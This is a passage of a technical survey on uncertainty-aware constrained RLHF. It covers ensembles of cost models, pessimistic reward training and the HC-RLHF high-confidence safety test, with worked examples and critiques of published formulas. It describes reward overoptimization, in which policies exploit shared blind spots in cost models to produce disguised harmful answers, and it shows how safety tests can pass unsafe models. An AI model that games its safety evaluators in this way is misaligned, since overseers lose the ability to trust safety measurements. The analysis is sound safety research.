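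| Rule | Cost of the disguised answer | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | 73% |
| Mean plus half the variance | 2.1 | 12% |
| Maximum | 4 | 3.5% |
| Mean plus two standard deviations ($k = 2$) | 4 | 3.5% |

The last two rows agree because only one model's estimate differs from the other four. None of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations above their mean, so with five models $k = 2$ always gives a cost at least as high as the maximum.

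The ensemble helps less when the multiplier is adaptive. With a cost limit of zero, the multiplier falls to about 0.57, but the ensemble still reduces the share of harmful answers from 94% to 43% and the true average cost from 3.6 to zero. The remaining harm comes from the limit itself, which permits some harmful answers as long as enough refusals offset them.

If all five models share the blind spot and score the disguised answer at −1, the standard deviation is zero. Every rule then returns −1, and the policy gives harmful answers 73% of the time, as it would with one cost model.

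Real policies can produce many disguised harmful answers, which makes shared errors more damaging. Suppose the policy has a fourth option, a disguised answer that all five models score at −1, and that the reference policy gives all four responses the same probability. With the mean, each disguised answer ends up with 42% of the probability. With the maximum, the one that a single model detects falls almost to zero, but the one that no model detects rises to 72%, so the total share of harmful answers falls only from 85% to 73%. Penalizing disagreement partly shifts the policy towards errors that the models share.

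### Deriving the rules from a distribution over costs

Researchers first proposed these rules as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$, and imagine an adversary who can replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution. The adversary pays a price of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case that the adversary can justify is an effective reward of

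$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Their paper is theoretical and deals only with rewards, but the formula extends to constrained RLHF. If the reward is known and the cost is uncertain, replacing $r$ with $r - \lambda c$ gives an effective cost of

$$\tilde c = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{\lambda c/\beta}\big]$$

For an ensemble, $p$ gives each model's score the same probability. The effective cost approaches the mean score when $\lambda/\beta$ is small and the maximum score when $\lambda/\beta$ is large. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the effective cost is exactly $\mu + \lambda\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $k$ determined by $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

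That value of $k$ cancels the average effect of normal errors with mean zero. Underestimating a cost by $e$ multiplies the response's weight in the trained policy by $e^{\lambda e/\beta}$. For these errors, the factor averages $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and the penalty divides the weight by exactly that amount. It does not correct for errors that average more than zero, such as those caused by a blind spot in the labels.

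Combining ensembles with an adaptive multiplier can make this formula less cautious when developers most need caution. When estimated costs are low, the multiplier falls and the effective cost moves towards the plain mean, even if the estimates are low because the models underestimate harm. Using a fixed $k$ or the maximum keeps the rule from changing in this way, although the multiplier still scales the result.

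For the five models in the example, the exact formula gives the disguised answer a cost of 2.4, and harmful answers fall to 10%. The normal approximation can give a cost higher than any model's score. At $\lambda = 3$ it gives 8.4, while the exact formula gives 3.5. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because outliers strongly affect the exact formula. But even the variance is hard to estimate from so few models, and with five its relative error is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues also stress that the penalty is useful only if the estimated variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty.

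### What reward ensembles achieved

The first systematic test of ensembles appeared in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger. They used the gold-model design described earlier, with 7 billion parameters in the gold model and 7 million to 1.3 billion in the proxy reward models. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, with different random seeds for the final layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to simulate disagreement among annotators.

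In best-of-n sampling, which draws many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. Scoring by the ensemble's minimum, or by its mean minus a variance penalty, showed no overoptimization, even when choosing from 12,500 responses. Scoring by the plain mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

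Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. A fifth model added little to the benefit of the first four.

These results are encouraging for random errors. But flipping a quarter of the labels at random leaves most labels correct for every type of response, unlike a blind spot in the harm labels.

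Eisenstein and colleagues studied errors shared by the models in an ensemble. They pretrained a language model, T5, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but their scores diverged on the responses that optimization favoured. For both summaries and assistant dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs usually gave their highest scores to different responses from the same set of 16.

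Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained with different seeds. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one whose members differed in their pretraining seeds. Taking the mean of the members' scores worked about as well as the cautious rules, and taking the minimum was generally worse. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was rarest with the ensembles that differed in pretraining, but it still occurred.

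Eisenstein and colleagues then found that when they trained an assistant for helpfulness against an ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The ensembles didn't prevent these changes because all their members scored these features highly.

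Every cost model might learn a similar shortcut for harm, giving a low cost to any response that opens like a refusal, because refusals in the training data are mostly safe. The training objective can also cause shared errors, such as the positive costs that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports for some harmless responses, because changing the random seed doesn't change the objective.

Later experiments with newer models confirmed that ensembles do not fully prevent over-optimization. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of four reward models with up to 2.7 billion parameters each. Whether they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalized its variance, the proxy score kept rising while the score from an 8-billion-parameter gold model eventually fell.

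### Cheaper estimates

A full ensemble takes a lot of memory and compute because every model must stay loaded and run on every response during reinforcement learning. A developer could use the same memory for one larger and more accurate model. Several methods are therefore designed to estimate uncertainty from a single network.

Ensemble members can share most of their weights. One large network can have several output layers, or heads, that each produce a score. Or each member can add its own small set of weights to the network through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) explored both. According to Yang, Robeyns and colleagues in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), it found that LoRA ensembles performed about as well as full ensembles in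 best-of-n sampling, while separate heads helped only a little. The literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025) also ranks LoRA ensembles above separate heads.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, obtained a better result with heads. They trained the shared network along with three heads and used the lowest of the three rewards. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this matched the gold score of a full ensemble of three and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. However, the heads share whatever the network fails to represent, so they are less diverse than the members of a full ensemble.

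Last-layer methods drop the ensemble altogether. A reward or cost model converts each response into a list of numbers, the embedding $e$, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the uncertainty of the score as

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$$

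The matrix $M$ is a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of $e e^\top$ over all the training responses, and $b$ is a constant. A response's uncertainty is low when the training data contain many embeddings similar to its own, and high when they contain few. For example, suppose all embeddings have length one and the identity matrix is multiplied by 1. If 99 training responses share an embedding and a new response has that embedding too, its uncertainty is $b/10$. A response whose embedding is at right angles to all the training embeddings has an uncertainty of $b$.

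Apart from the constant $b$, the formula doesn't depend on the labels. If annotators mistakenly marked all 99 responses as safe, the uncertainty would still be $b/10$. The method measures how unfamiliar a response is, so it can miss the cost model's errors on entirely familiar responses. The formula's link to the true error also relies on a theorem about infinitely wide networks.

Yang and colleagues use a Bayesian method called Laplace-LoRA. They train a reward model with LoRA as usual, then approximate the plausible values of the added weights with a normal distribution centred on the trained values. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would make the model fit the training data much worse, and wide in directions where the data barely constrain the weights. This gives each score a variance, which they multiply by a constant and subtract from the reward.

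Their test used a 70-million-parameter reward model and best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses. The penalty considerably reduced overoptimization and performed similarly whether it was based on the variance or the standard deviation. As with the last-layer method, adding training examples of one type shrinks the variance even if those examples are mislabeled.

Yang and colleagues also combine Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble, treating the members' errors as independent. Under that assumption, if five members each have variance $V$, their mean has variance $V/5$. But if all the members make the same error, the variance of the mean is still $V$, and assuming independence would reduce the penalty fivefold without making the ensemble more accurate.

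### Pessimism built into training

Other methods change the training procedure instead of adding a penalty to each score. PET, a method from Xu and colleagues, trains an ordinary reward model to be pessimistic. It repeatedly draws 64 responses, picks the one with the highest reward, and lowers that reward relative to the reward of a response from a reference policy. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions consistent with the preference data, so the training lowers high rewards that the data do not support.

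The effect was large when Xu and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter policies to summarize text without a KL penalty. A judge preferred the policy's summaries to human ones 7.2% of the time when it was trained with the ordinary reward model, and 40.8% of the time when it was trained with the pessimistic one. But the ordinary reward model reached 40.2% with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty more than it improved the summaries.

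A version of PET for constrained RLHF would look for responses with high reward and low predicted cost, then raise their predicted cost as far as the harm labels allow. This could correct costs where the labels are sparse. But if the labels wrongly mark a type of harm as safe, the term that keeps predictions consistent with the labels would also keep the predicted cost of that harm low. PET's theoretical guarantee assumes that the preferences come from the true reward, which rules out systematic labeling mistakes.

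Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and vary the strength of the KL penalty. They multiply each response's contribution to the penalty by the variance of its reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\hat R(y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

Variance-aware fine-tuning lets the policy move freely towards responses with reliable scores but keeps it closer to the reference policy on uncertain ones. GPT-2, a small language model, was fine-tuned 80 times with this method and 80 times with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the average of ten reward models as the reward. A larger reward model scored 5% of the variance-aware policies below the starting model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. Average quality did not differ significantly between the two methods.

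Staying close to the reference policy limits harm only if the reference policy is itself safe. In the example, with $\hat R = r - \lambda\bar c$ and a variance of 6.25 for the disguised answer and 1 for each of the other two responses, the best policy gives harmful answers about 21% of the time. This is much better than 73% but worse than the 3.5% from adding two standard deviations to the cost, because the reference policy gives the disguised answer a third of the time. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that errors average zero and are independent across responses, but a shared blind spot violates both assumptions.

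AdvPO, a third approach, from Zhang and colleagues, trains the policy against the single worst reward function that is still plausible. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst about each response separately. In an example with costs, a policy gives two responses with equal probability, and its average cost must not exceed zero. One cost model scores the responses −3 and 1, and another scores them 1 and −3. The average is −1 under either model, so the policy meets the limit. Taking the higher cost for each response gives an average of 1, which breaks the limit. If one of the models is entirely right, the per-response rule is needlessly strict. But if the higher score is right for each response, the true average is 1 and only the per-response rule detects the violation.

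AdvPO's summaries won 77% and lost 20% of comparisons against those of a policy trained with an ensemble penalty. Part of that advantage came from another component, which compares the policy's responses with good reference answers. Without this component, AdvPO lost 74% of comparisons against the full version.

Dai, Chen and colleagues penalize unfamiliar text directly. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. During reinforcement learning, any token to which the model gives almost no probability receives the lowest possible value, while the values of other tokens stay the same. With this method, the gold score rose throughout training, which it did not do with the ensembles. But the method would not penalize a disguised harmful answer made up entirely of ordinary phrases.

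### Whether disagreement is high where harm is underestimated

All of the ensemble rules assume that disagreement is greater where the models underestimate harm. To see when this could fail, split model $i$'s underestimate of a response's cost into a part $a$ that all the models share and a part $\epsilon_i$ that is specific to that model:

$$c - \hat c_i = a + \epsilon_i$$

The shared part $a$ cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's, so disagreement depends only on the $\epsilon_i$. Adding models shrinks the average of the $\epsilon_i$ but doesn't change $a$.

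Experiments on rewards only partly support the assumption. When Coste and colleagues trained policies on the mean of an ensemble with noisy labels, disagreement rose about 2.5-fold during training because the policies were moving towards responses that some models overrated. With a variance penalty, disagreement rose by only about 20%.

In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues compared uncertainty with the gap between proxy and gold rewards during training. Their last-layer estimate rose with the gap on both assistant dialogue and summaries. Disagreement among three reward models of three billion parameters each tracked the gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five models did not fix this. When they used each estimate in the same kind of penalty, the last-layer version won 64% of comparisons on summaries and lost 26%. However, the last-layer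 estimate came from a single seven-billion-parameter model, so the larger network may explain some of the difference.

An earlier study by Gleave and Irving (2022), cited by Ahmed and colleagues, was also discouraging. In it, they found that disagreement among heads on a shared network was only weakly related to error. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the study's summarization tasks may explain the result, since their own data contained more varied questions.

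Accuracy also falls as policies move away from the training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues found that their proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between familiar responses, but on only 58.10% when the responses contained tokens that its training data did not support. An estimate of unfamiliarity can detect this kind of error, but not wrong labels on familiar responses. The gold-model experiments barely test for wrong labels, because the gold model both supplies the labels and serves as the ground truth.

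Researchers could test the assumption directly for harm by collecting a trained policy's responses that an independent source labels harmful. They could then check whether the cost models disagree more about the responses whose harm they underestimate than about those they score correctly. The safety classifiers discussed earlier often missed the same harmful responses, which suggests that the cost models would disagree little about many of the responses they underestimate.

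### Cost ensembles inside a constraint

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model under a harm limit computed from several learned cost models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists several successors to Safe RLHF but describes none of them as using an ensemble.

Results from reward ensembles make it reasonable to expect some benefit from ensembling cost models. Cost models are usually the same kind of network as reward models and are trained on similar comparisons, so random variation in training should affect both. An ensemble should therefore reduce underestimates that are specific to one cost model, especially if its members differ in pretraining or learn from different annotators.

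The size of the benefit is much less certain. The reward experiments mostly measure average quality, which a method can improve without reducing rare severe harms. The best value of $k$ for a reward ensemble may also not suit a cost ensemble, because the multiplier changes the strength of the penalty during training. Unlike a reward ensemble, a cost ensemble can also use up the policy's room under the cost limit. If the average cost is −1 and the average standard deviation is 0.5, setting $k = 2$ raises the average to zero, which leaves no room under a limit of zero. Any further disagreement then raises the multiplier and pushes the policy towards refusing, including on benign requests.

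An experiment would also need an independent measure of harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* plots the harmfulness of its policies' responses using its own trained cost model. If researchers evaluated a cost ensemble that way, a policy that exploited errors shared by all the members would look safe.

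## Upper confidence bounds on expected harm cost

The ensemble rules add a standard deviation that measures how much several cost models' scores for one response differ. HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback) also adds a standard deviation to the average cost, but it uses a single cost model and measures how much the scores vary across responses. From this it calculates an upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost, which is a value that the average exceeds with at most a chosen probability.

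The method comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, published in June 2025 by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Sony AI. It has four steps:

1. Split the available prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy on the training set under a limit stricter than the real one.
3. Have the trained model answer the test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
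4. Return the model if the bound is within the real limit, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The paper proves that this procedure returns a model over the limit with probability at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses. The experiments use $\delta = 0.1$.

### The Seldonian framework

The guarantee follows a general scheme from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. Let $a$ be a learning algorithm, $D$ its data and $a(D)$ the model it produces. The user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that positive values are unacceptable. The algorithm must then satisfy

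$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user needs to know how to measure the behaviour in data, but doesn't need to know beforehand which models are safe. The algorithm's designer is responsible for making the guarantee hold.

In one demonstration, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and $g$ measured whether a new dosing policy made dangerously low blood sugar more common. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never adopted a policy that made it more common, while a standard algorithm often did, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar.

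Seldonian algorithms must be able to return no solution. According to the framework's website at UMass, a user may ask for something impossible or demand high confidence while supplying very little data. HC-RLHF defines "no solution found" as safe and leaves the next step to the developer, who might keep the base model. An algorithm that never returned a model would therefore satisfy the guarantee, so a useful method must also find models that pass the safety test.

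For HC-RLHF, the measure of undesirable behaviour is the average learned cost minus the cost limit $\tau$:

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] - \tau$$

### Training under a stricter limit

Training maximizes the usual reward with a KL penalty, subject to

$$\hat\mu + K(\delta)\,\hat S \le \tau$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of recent responses. The multiplier on the standard deviation is

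$$K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size in training, $n_s$ is the number of test prompts, and $t_{1-\delta,k}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of Student's t-distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. For $\delta = 0.1$ and a large sample, this quantile is about 1.28.

Each fraction, multiplied by the standard deviation, is a standard allowance for sampling error in an average. The first covers the noise in a training batch, and the second accounts in advance for the allowance that the final test will make. The factors 4 and 2 enlarge both because training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same prompts and keeps the changes that lower the measured cost. Some of those reductions are due to luck, so the training data make the policy look safer than it is. The paper uses these two factors because they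 balanced safety and helpfulness well in its experiments, and gives no derivation for them.

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, as in Safe RLHF, so a policy whose average cost is acceptable can still be penalized if its costs vary widely.

### The final test

After training, the developer freezes the model and has it answer $m$ test prompts. Each answer gives a test value $z_i = C(x_i,y_i) - \tau$. With $\bar z$ for their mean and $s$ for their standard deviation, the upper confidence bound is

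$$U = \bar z + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

The algorithm returns the model only if $U \le 0$.

The bound is exact if the average $\bar z$ follows a normal distribution. With thousands of prompts and no extreme scores, that is a good approximation. A developer who doesn't want to rely on it can use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which requires only that every test value lie in a known range from $a$ to $b$:

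$$U_H = \bar z + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Hoeffding's bound is looser than the t-based bound because it allows for the worst distribution within the range. If costs lie between −20 and 20, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.68 to the average of 4,000 test values, while the t-based bound adds 0.10 if the standard deviation is 5. A cost model also has no built-in maximum score, so the developer would have to cap its output to use Hoeffding's inequality, and a cap lowers the measured cost of the worst responses.

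Suppose the algorithm's result is unsafe, so that $g > 0$. The algorithm must have returned the trained model, because "no solution found" counts as $g = 0$. The model therefore passed, which means $U \le 0$, so its $g$ exceeds its upper confidence bound $U$. A valid bound fails in this way with probability at most $\delta$, so the probability of an unsafe result is also at most $\delta$.

This argument does not use the training constraint, so the test provides the same guarantee however badly training went. $K$ affects only how often a model passes.

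The argument requires test prompts that had no influence on training. A developer who adjusts the settings and retests on the same prompts until a model passes loses the guarantee. Using fresh prompts for each attempt doesn't fully solve the problem, because if ten successive models are all just over the limit and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

$\delta$ limits the share of all runs that return an unsafe model, counting runs that return nothing, so the share of returned models that are unsafe can be higher than $\delta$. If a developer's training always produces models slightly over the limit, a test with $\delta = 0.1$ rejects at least 90% of them, but every model it passes is unsafe.

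### How large the two allowances are

The paper reports 4,000 test prompts, $\delta = 0.1$, and 16 prompts on each of four processors, which makes a batch of 64. For illustration, suppose that the policy's costs have a standard deviation of 5. Then

$$K = 4 \times \frac{1.295}{8} + 2\times\frac{1.282}{63.2} \approx 0.65 + 0.04 = 0.69$$

and the training allowance is $0.69 \times 5 \approx 3.4$. The test allowance is only $5 \times 1.282/63.2 \approx 0.10$. With a limit of zero, training pushes the average cost down to about −3.4, while the test accepts anything below about −0.1.

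A model that just meets the training constraint is then more than 40 standard errors below the real limit, so it will practically always pass the test. A model can fail only if training misses the constraint by a wide margin or the test prompts differ greatly from the training prompts.

Nearly all of the training allowance comes from the batch size. A batch of 6,400 would cut the allowance from 3.4 to about 0.5 without changing the policy or its possible harms. The right value of $B$ is also debatable, because the experiments estimated $\hat\mu$ and $\hat S$ from the 256 most recent costs on each of the four processors, or 1,024 in total. If $B$ were 1,024, the allowance would be about 1.0.

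$K$ shrinks as the sample grows, as an allowance for sampling error should, but this makes $K\hat S$ a poor guard against anything else. With enough data, $K$ approaches zero and the training constraint becomes the one in Safe RLHF, no matter how inaccurate the cost model is or how severe the rarest harms are.

There is no settled rule for dividing the prompts. UMass' *Safety Test*, a page from a tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, puts 60% of the data in the test set and describes the choice as arbitrary. About 5% is enough for HC-RLHF, because 4,000 test prompts already reduce the test allowance to 0.1 points in this example.

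### How the deviation term treats each response

A penalty on the standard deviation might seem to steer the policy away from doubtful responses, as an ensemble penalty can. To see what it does, write $\mu$ and $S$ for the mean and standard deviation of the policy's costs. Since $S^2 = \mathbb{E}[C^2] - \mu^2$, the gradient of $S$ with respect to the policy's weights is

$$\nabla S = \frac{\nabla\mathbb{E}[C^2] - 2\mu\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[C]}{2S}$$

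At each training step, the term $KS$ therefore acts like an extra cost of $K(C^2 - 2\mu C)/(2S)$ on every response. Completing the square gives

$$\frac{K(C^2-2\mu C)}{2S} = \frac{K(C-\mu)^2}{2S} - \frac{K\mu^2}{2S}$$

The last term is the same for all responses, so it doesn't affect which ones training favours. The rest is a penalty on distance from the average, in either direction.

With $K = 0.69$ and $S = 5$, a response that scores 10 points above or below the average incurs an extra cost of 6.9. This penalty makes the obviously harmful response much less attractive, but it also cancels most of the very safe one's advantage. Once a response scores more than $S/K$, or about 7.3 points, below the average, lowering its score further raises its effective cost. Relative to an average response, one that scores 7.3 points lower has an effective cost of −3.6, and one that scores 10 points lower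 has −3.1.

The formula uses only the cost model's score, so it cannot identify responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. If a response's true cost is 10 points above the average but its score is exactly average, the deviation term adds nothing to that score.

The deviation term makes the problem worse in the earlier example with three responses. After training with $\lambda = \beta = 1$, the policy had an estimated average cost of −1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.97, and it mostly gave the disguised harmful answer, which the cost model scored at −1. With $K = 0.69$, the deviation term adds about 0.8 to the cost of the refusal but only 0.1 to that of the disguised answer, so the refusal's advantage shrinks from 2 points to 1.3.

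If this were the only prompt, the best policy at the same multiplier would always give the disguised answer, because a policy that always gives one response has no spread. A real policy answers many prompts and cannot remove the spread by changing its response to one of them. But the term still favours responses that score close to the average, and a disguised harm may well be one of them.

### Two slips in the published formulas

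The paper combines the reward, the cost and the deviation term into one augmented reward for training. The final formula divides the deviation term by $2\,\mathbb{E}[C]$, although the line before it correctly divides by $2S$. If the average cost is −5 and the standard deviation is 5, the printed denominator is −10 instead of 10, which turns the penalty on spread into an equally large bonus. If the average cost is close to zero, the term becomes very large. Since the derivation is right, this is most likely a typo that didn't affect the experiments.

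The other slip is in the final test. The definition of $g$ subtracts the limit $\tau$ from the average cost, but the printed algorithm uses the raw costs as test values and then checks whether their upper bound is below zero. The two versions agree only when $\tau = 0$. With a stricter limit of −12, a model with an average cost of −5 would pass the printed test despite being 7 points over the limit.

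The same omission affects the proof's claim that each test value has an expected value of $g$. Subtracting $\tau$ from every cost, as in the definition of $z_i$ above, makes the proof hold for any limit.

### The experiments

The experiments used three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each was first trained on the Alpaca examples to follow instructions. The reward and cost models were trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in BeaverTails, and the Safe RLHF baseline used the same reward and cost models.

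#### Failure rates

To check the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times with the smallest model, a cost limit of zero and $\delta = 0.1$, each time on a resampled set of 1,000 training prompts. None of the 30 resulting models had an average cost above the limit, as estimated on a large held-out set.

If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would occur about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. But every model also passed the final test, and none was unsafe, so the experiment does not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. The low failure rate may be due entirely to the strict training constraint.

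A limit of zero may also be lenient. HC-RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons alone, so its zero has no fixed meaning. In later experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, Chittepu and colleagues trained a cost model on the same kind of data with the same comparison loss. The starting model's average cost was about zero, yet the cost model rated only 55% of its responses safe. If the scale was similar in the HC-RLHF experiments, meeting the limit required little more than being no more harmful, on average, than the starting model.

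A second experiment varied the limit for Llama-3.2-3B, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

The two constraints would lead one to expect this result. Safe RLHF targets an average harm cost at the limit, so a small training error can leave the model above it, while HC-RLHF targets a lower average. But the researchers ran each setting only once, and they acknowledge that a single trial cannot establish a failure rate. They argue that Safe RLHF gives a developer no reliable way to know beforehand which limits it will meet. That is true of its training procedure, but a developer could apply HC-RLHF's final test to a model trained with Safe RLHF and get the same guarantee.

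#### Comparisons of quality

The cost model classified between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher 70.2% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 92.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B. These figures come from the same reward and cost models used in training.

The comparisons by an outside judge are more informative. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but its appendix identifies it as GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. The judge compared answers to 100 test prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also compared answers for overall quality, with priority on harmlessness, using a separate set of prompts on topics such as crime, insults and privacy.

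| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, overall | 27.7% | 55.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall | 34.9% | 44.6% | 20.5% |

HC-RLHF won more often than it lost in every row. The evidence is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness, where neither result is statistically significant on its own. Ignoring ties, a fair coin would produce a gap at least as large as 46 to 29 about 6% of the time.

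The gain in helpfulness is puzzling because HC-RLHF's constraint is stricter than Safe RLHF's at the same limit, and tightening a constraint cannot raise the best achievable value of the training objective. Something other than the confidence bound probably contributed, possibly the optimizer. HC-RLHF replaced the original Safe RLHF's PPO with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, sampling two responses per prompt and using each one's reward as a baseline for the other.

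The comparison also lacks a control for the effect of the bound. A Safe RLHF model could be trained with the same optimizer and a fixed limit of about −3.4, which would restrict average cost similarly without including a standard deviation in the constraint. If it did as well as HC-RLHF, the benefit would come from the stricter limit alone. The researchers also did not measure how many benign requests each model refused, so it is unclear whether HC-RLHF's lower costs came partly from over-refusal.

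### What the bound covers

The theorem holds for the learned cost model's average score on prompts like those in the test set. How much it protects users depends on how closely that average tracks the harm they will encounter.

Write $\hat c$ for the learned cost, $c$ for the true cost, and $b = \mathbb{E}[c] - \mathbb{E}[\hat c]$ for the average underestimate on the trained policy's responses. When the confidence bound holds, a model that passes satisfies

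$$\mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau + b$$

The test does not limit $b$. In the three-response example, the policy's estimated average cost is −1.5 and its true average is 2.1, so $b$ is 3.6. With 4,000 test responses, the upper confidence bound would be about −1.49, and the policy would pass a limit of zero almost every time. A guarantee about true harm would need a separate bound on $b$, which some of the work on safety margins studies.

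The diabetes demonstration did not have this gap, because the simulator reported the patient's blood sugar directly. With a language model, nobody has measured the harm directly, so the cost model's estimate is used instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes this clear in its definitions, where $g$ contains the learned cost, but its summary describes the guarantee more broadly as one against returning unsafe solutions, and a reader could easily take "unsafe" to mean harmful to people.

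The framework would allow a better measurement if annotators labelled the test responses directly, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. If they found harm in 2% of 4,000 responses, Hoeffding's inequality would put the upper bound at 3.7% with 90% confidence. That would bound how often such annotators would judge the model's responses harmful, without using a cost model. It would require 4,000 new labels for every model tested, and it would still miss any harm that the annotators all failed to recognise. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

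An easier change would be to test the pessimistic cost from an ensemble instead of a single model's score. The proof works for any fixed scoring rule, so the developer could bound the average of the highest score among five cost models. The bound would then account for sampling error and some model error, though only model errors on which the five models differ.

The guarantee also requires prompts in deployment to come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose the limit on average cost is zero, and a model averages −3 on ordinary prompts and 15 on jailbreaks. If jailbreaks make up 1% of the test prompts, the overall average is −2.8 and the model passes easily. If they make up 20% of prompts after release, the average rises to 0.6 and exceeds the limit, although neither the model nor the cost model has changed.

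Such a shift is likely, because people who want harmful answers will repeat whatever works. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that new attacks and changing language can weaken the guarantee. It leaves such shifts to future work and claims only to provide the first algorithm of this kind for prompts that don't change. This is a fair statement of scope, but it excludes the conditions under which a developer would most want a guarantee. Retesting on recent prompts would help if each new test used its own share of the total failure probability.

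The bound applies to the average harm cost. Chittepu, who led the work on HC-RLHF, and colleagues later argued that a limit on expected cost can miss rare catastrophic responses, even when it holds with high confidence.

### Guarantees from preferences

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) introduced POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement), a related method that aims at the true objective instead of a learned score. Thomas and Niekum also worked on HC-RLHF.

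The user of POSTPI supplies a set of preference comparisons, an initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With $J$ for a policy's average true reward, which the algorithm never observes, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(J(a(D)) < J(\pi_{\text{init}})\big) \le \delta$$

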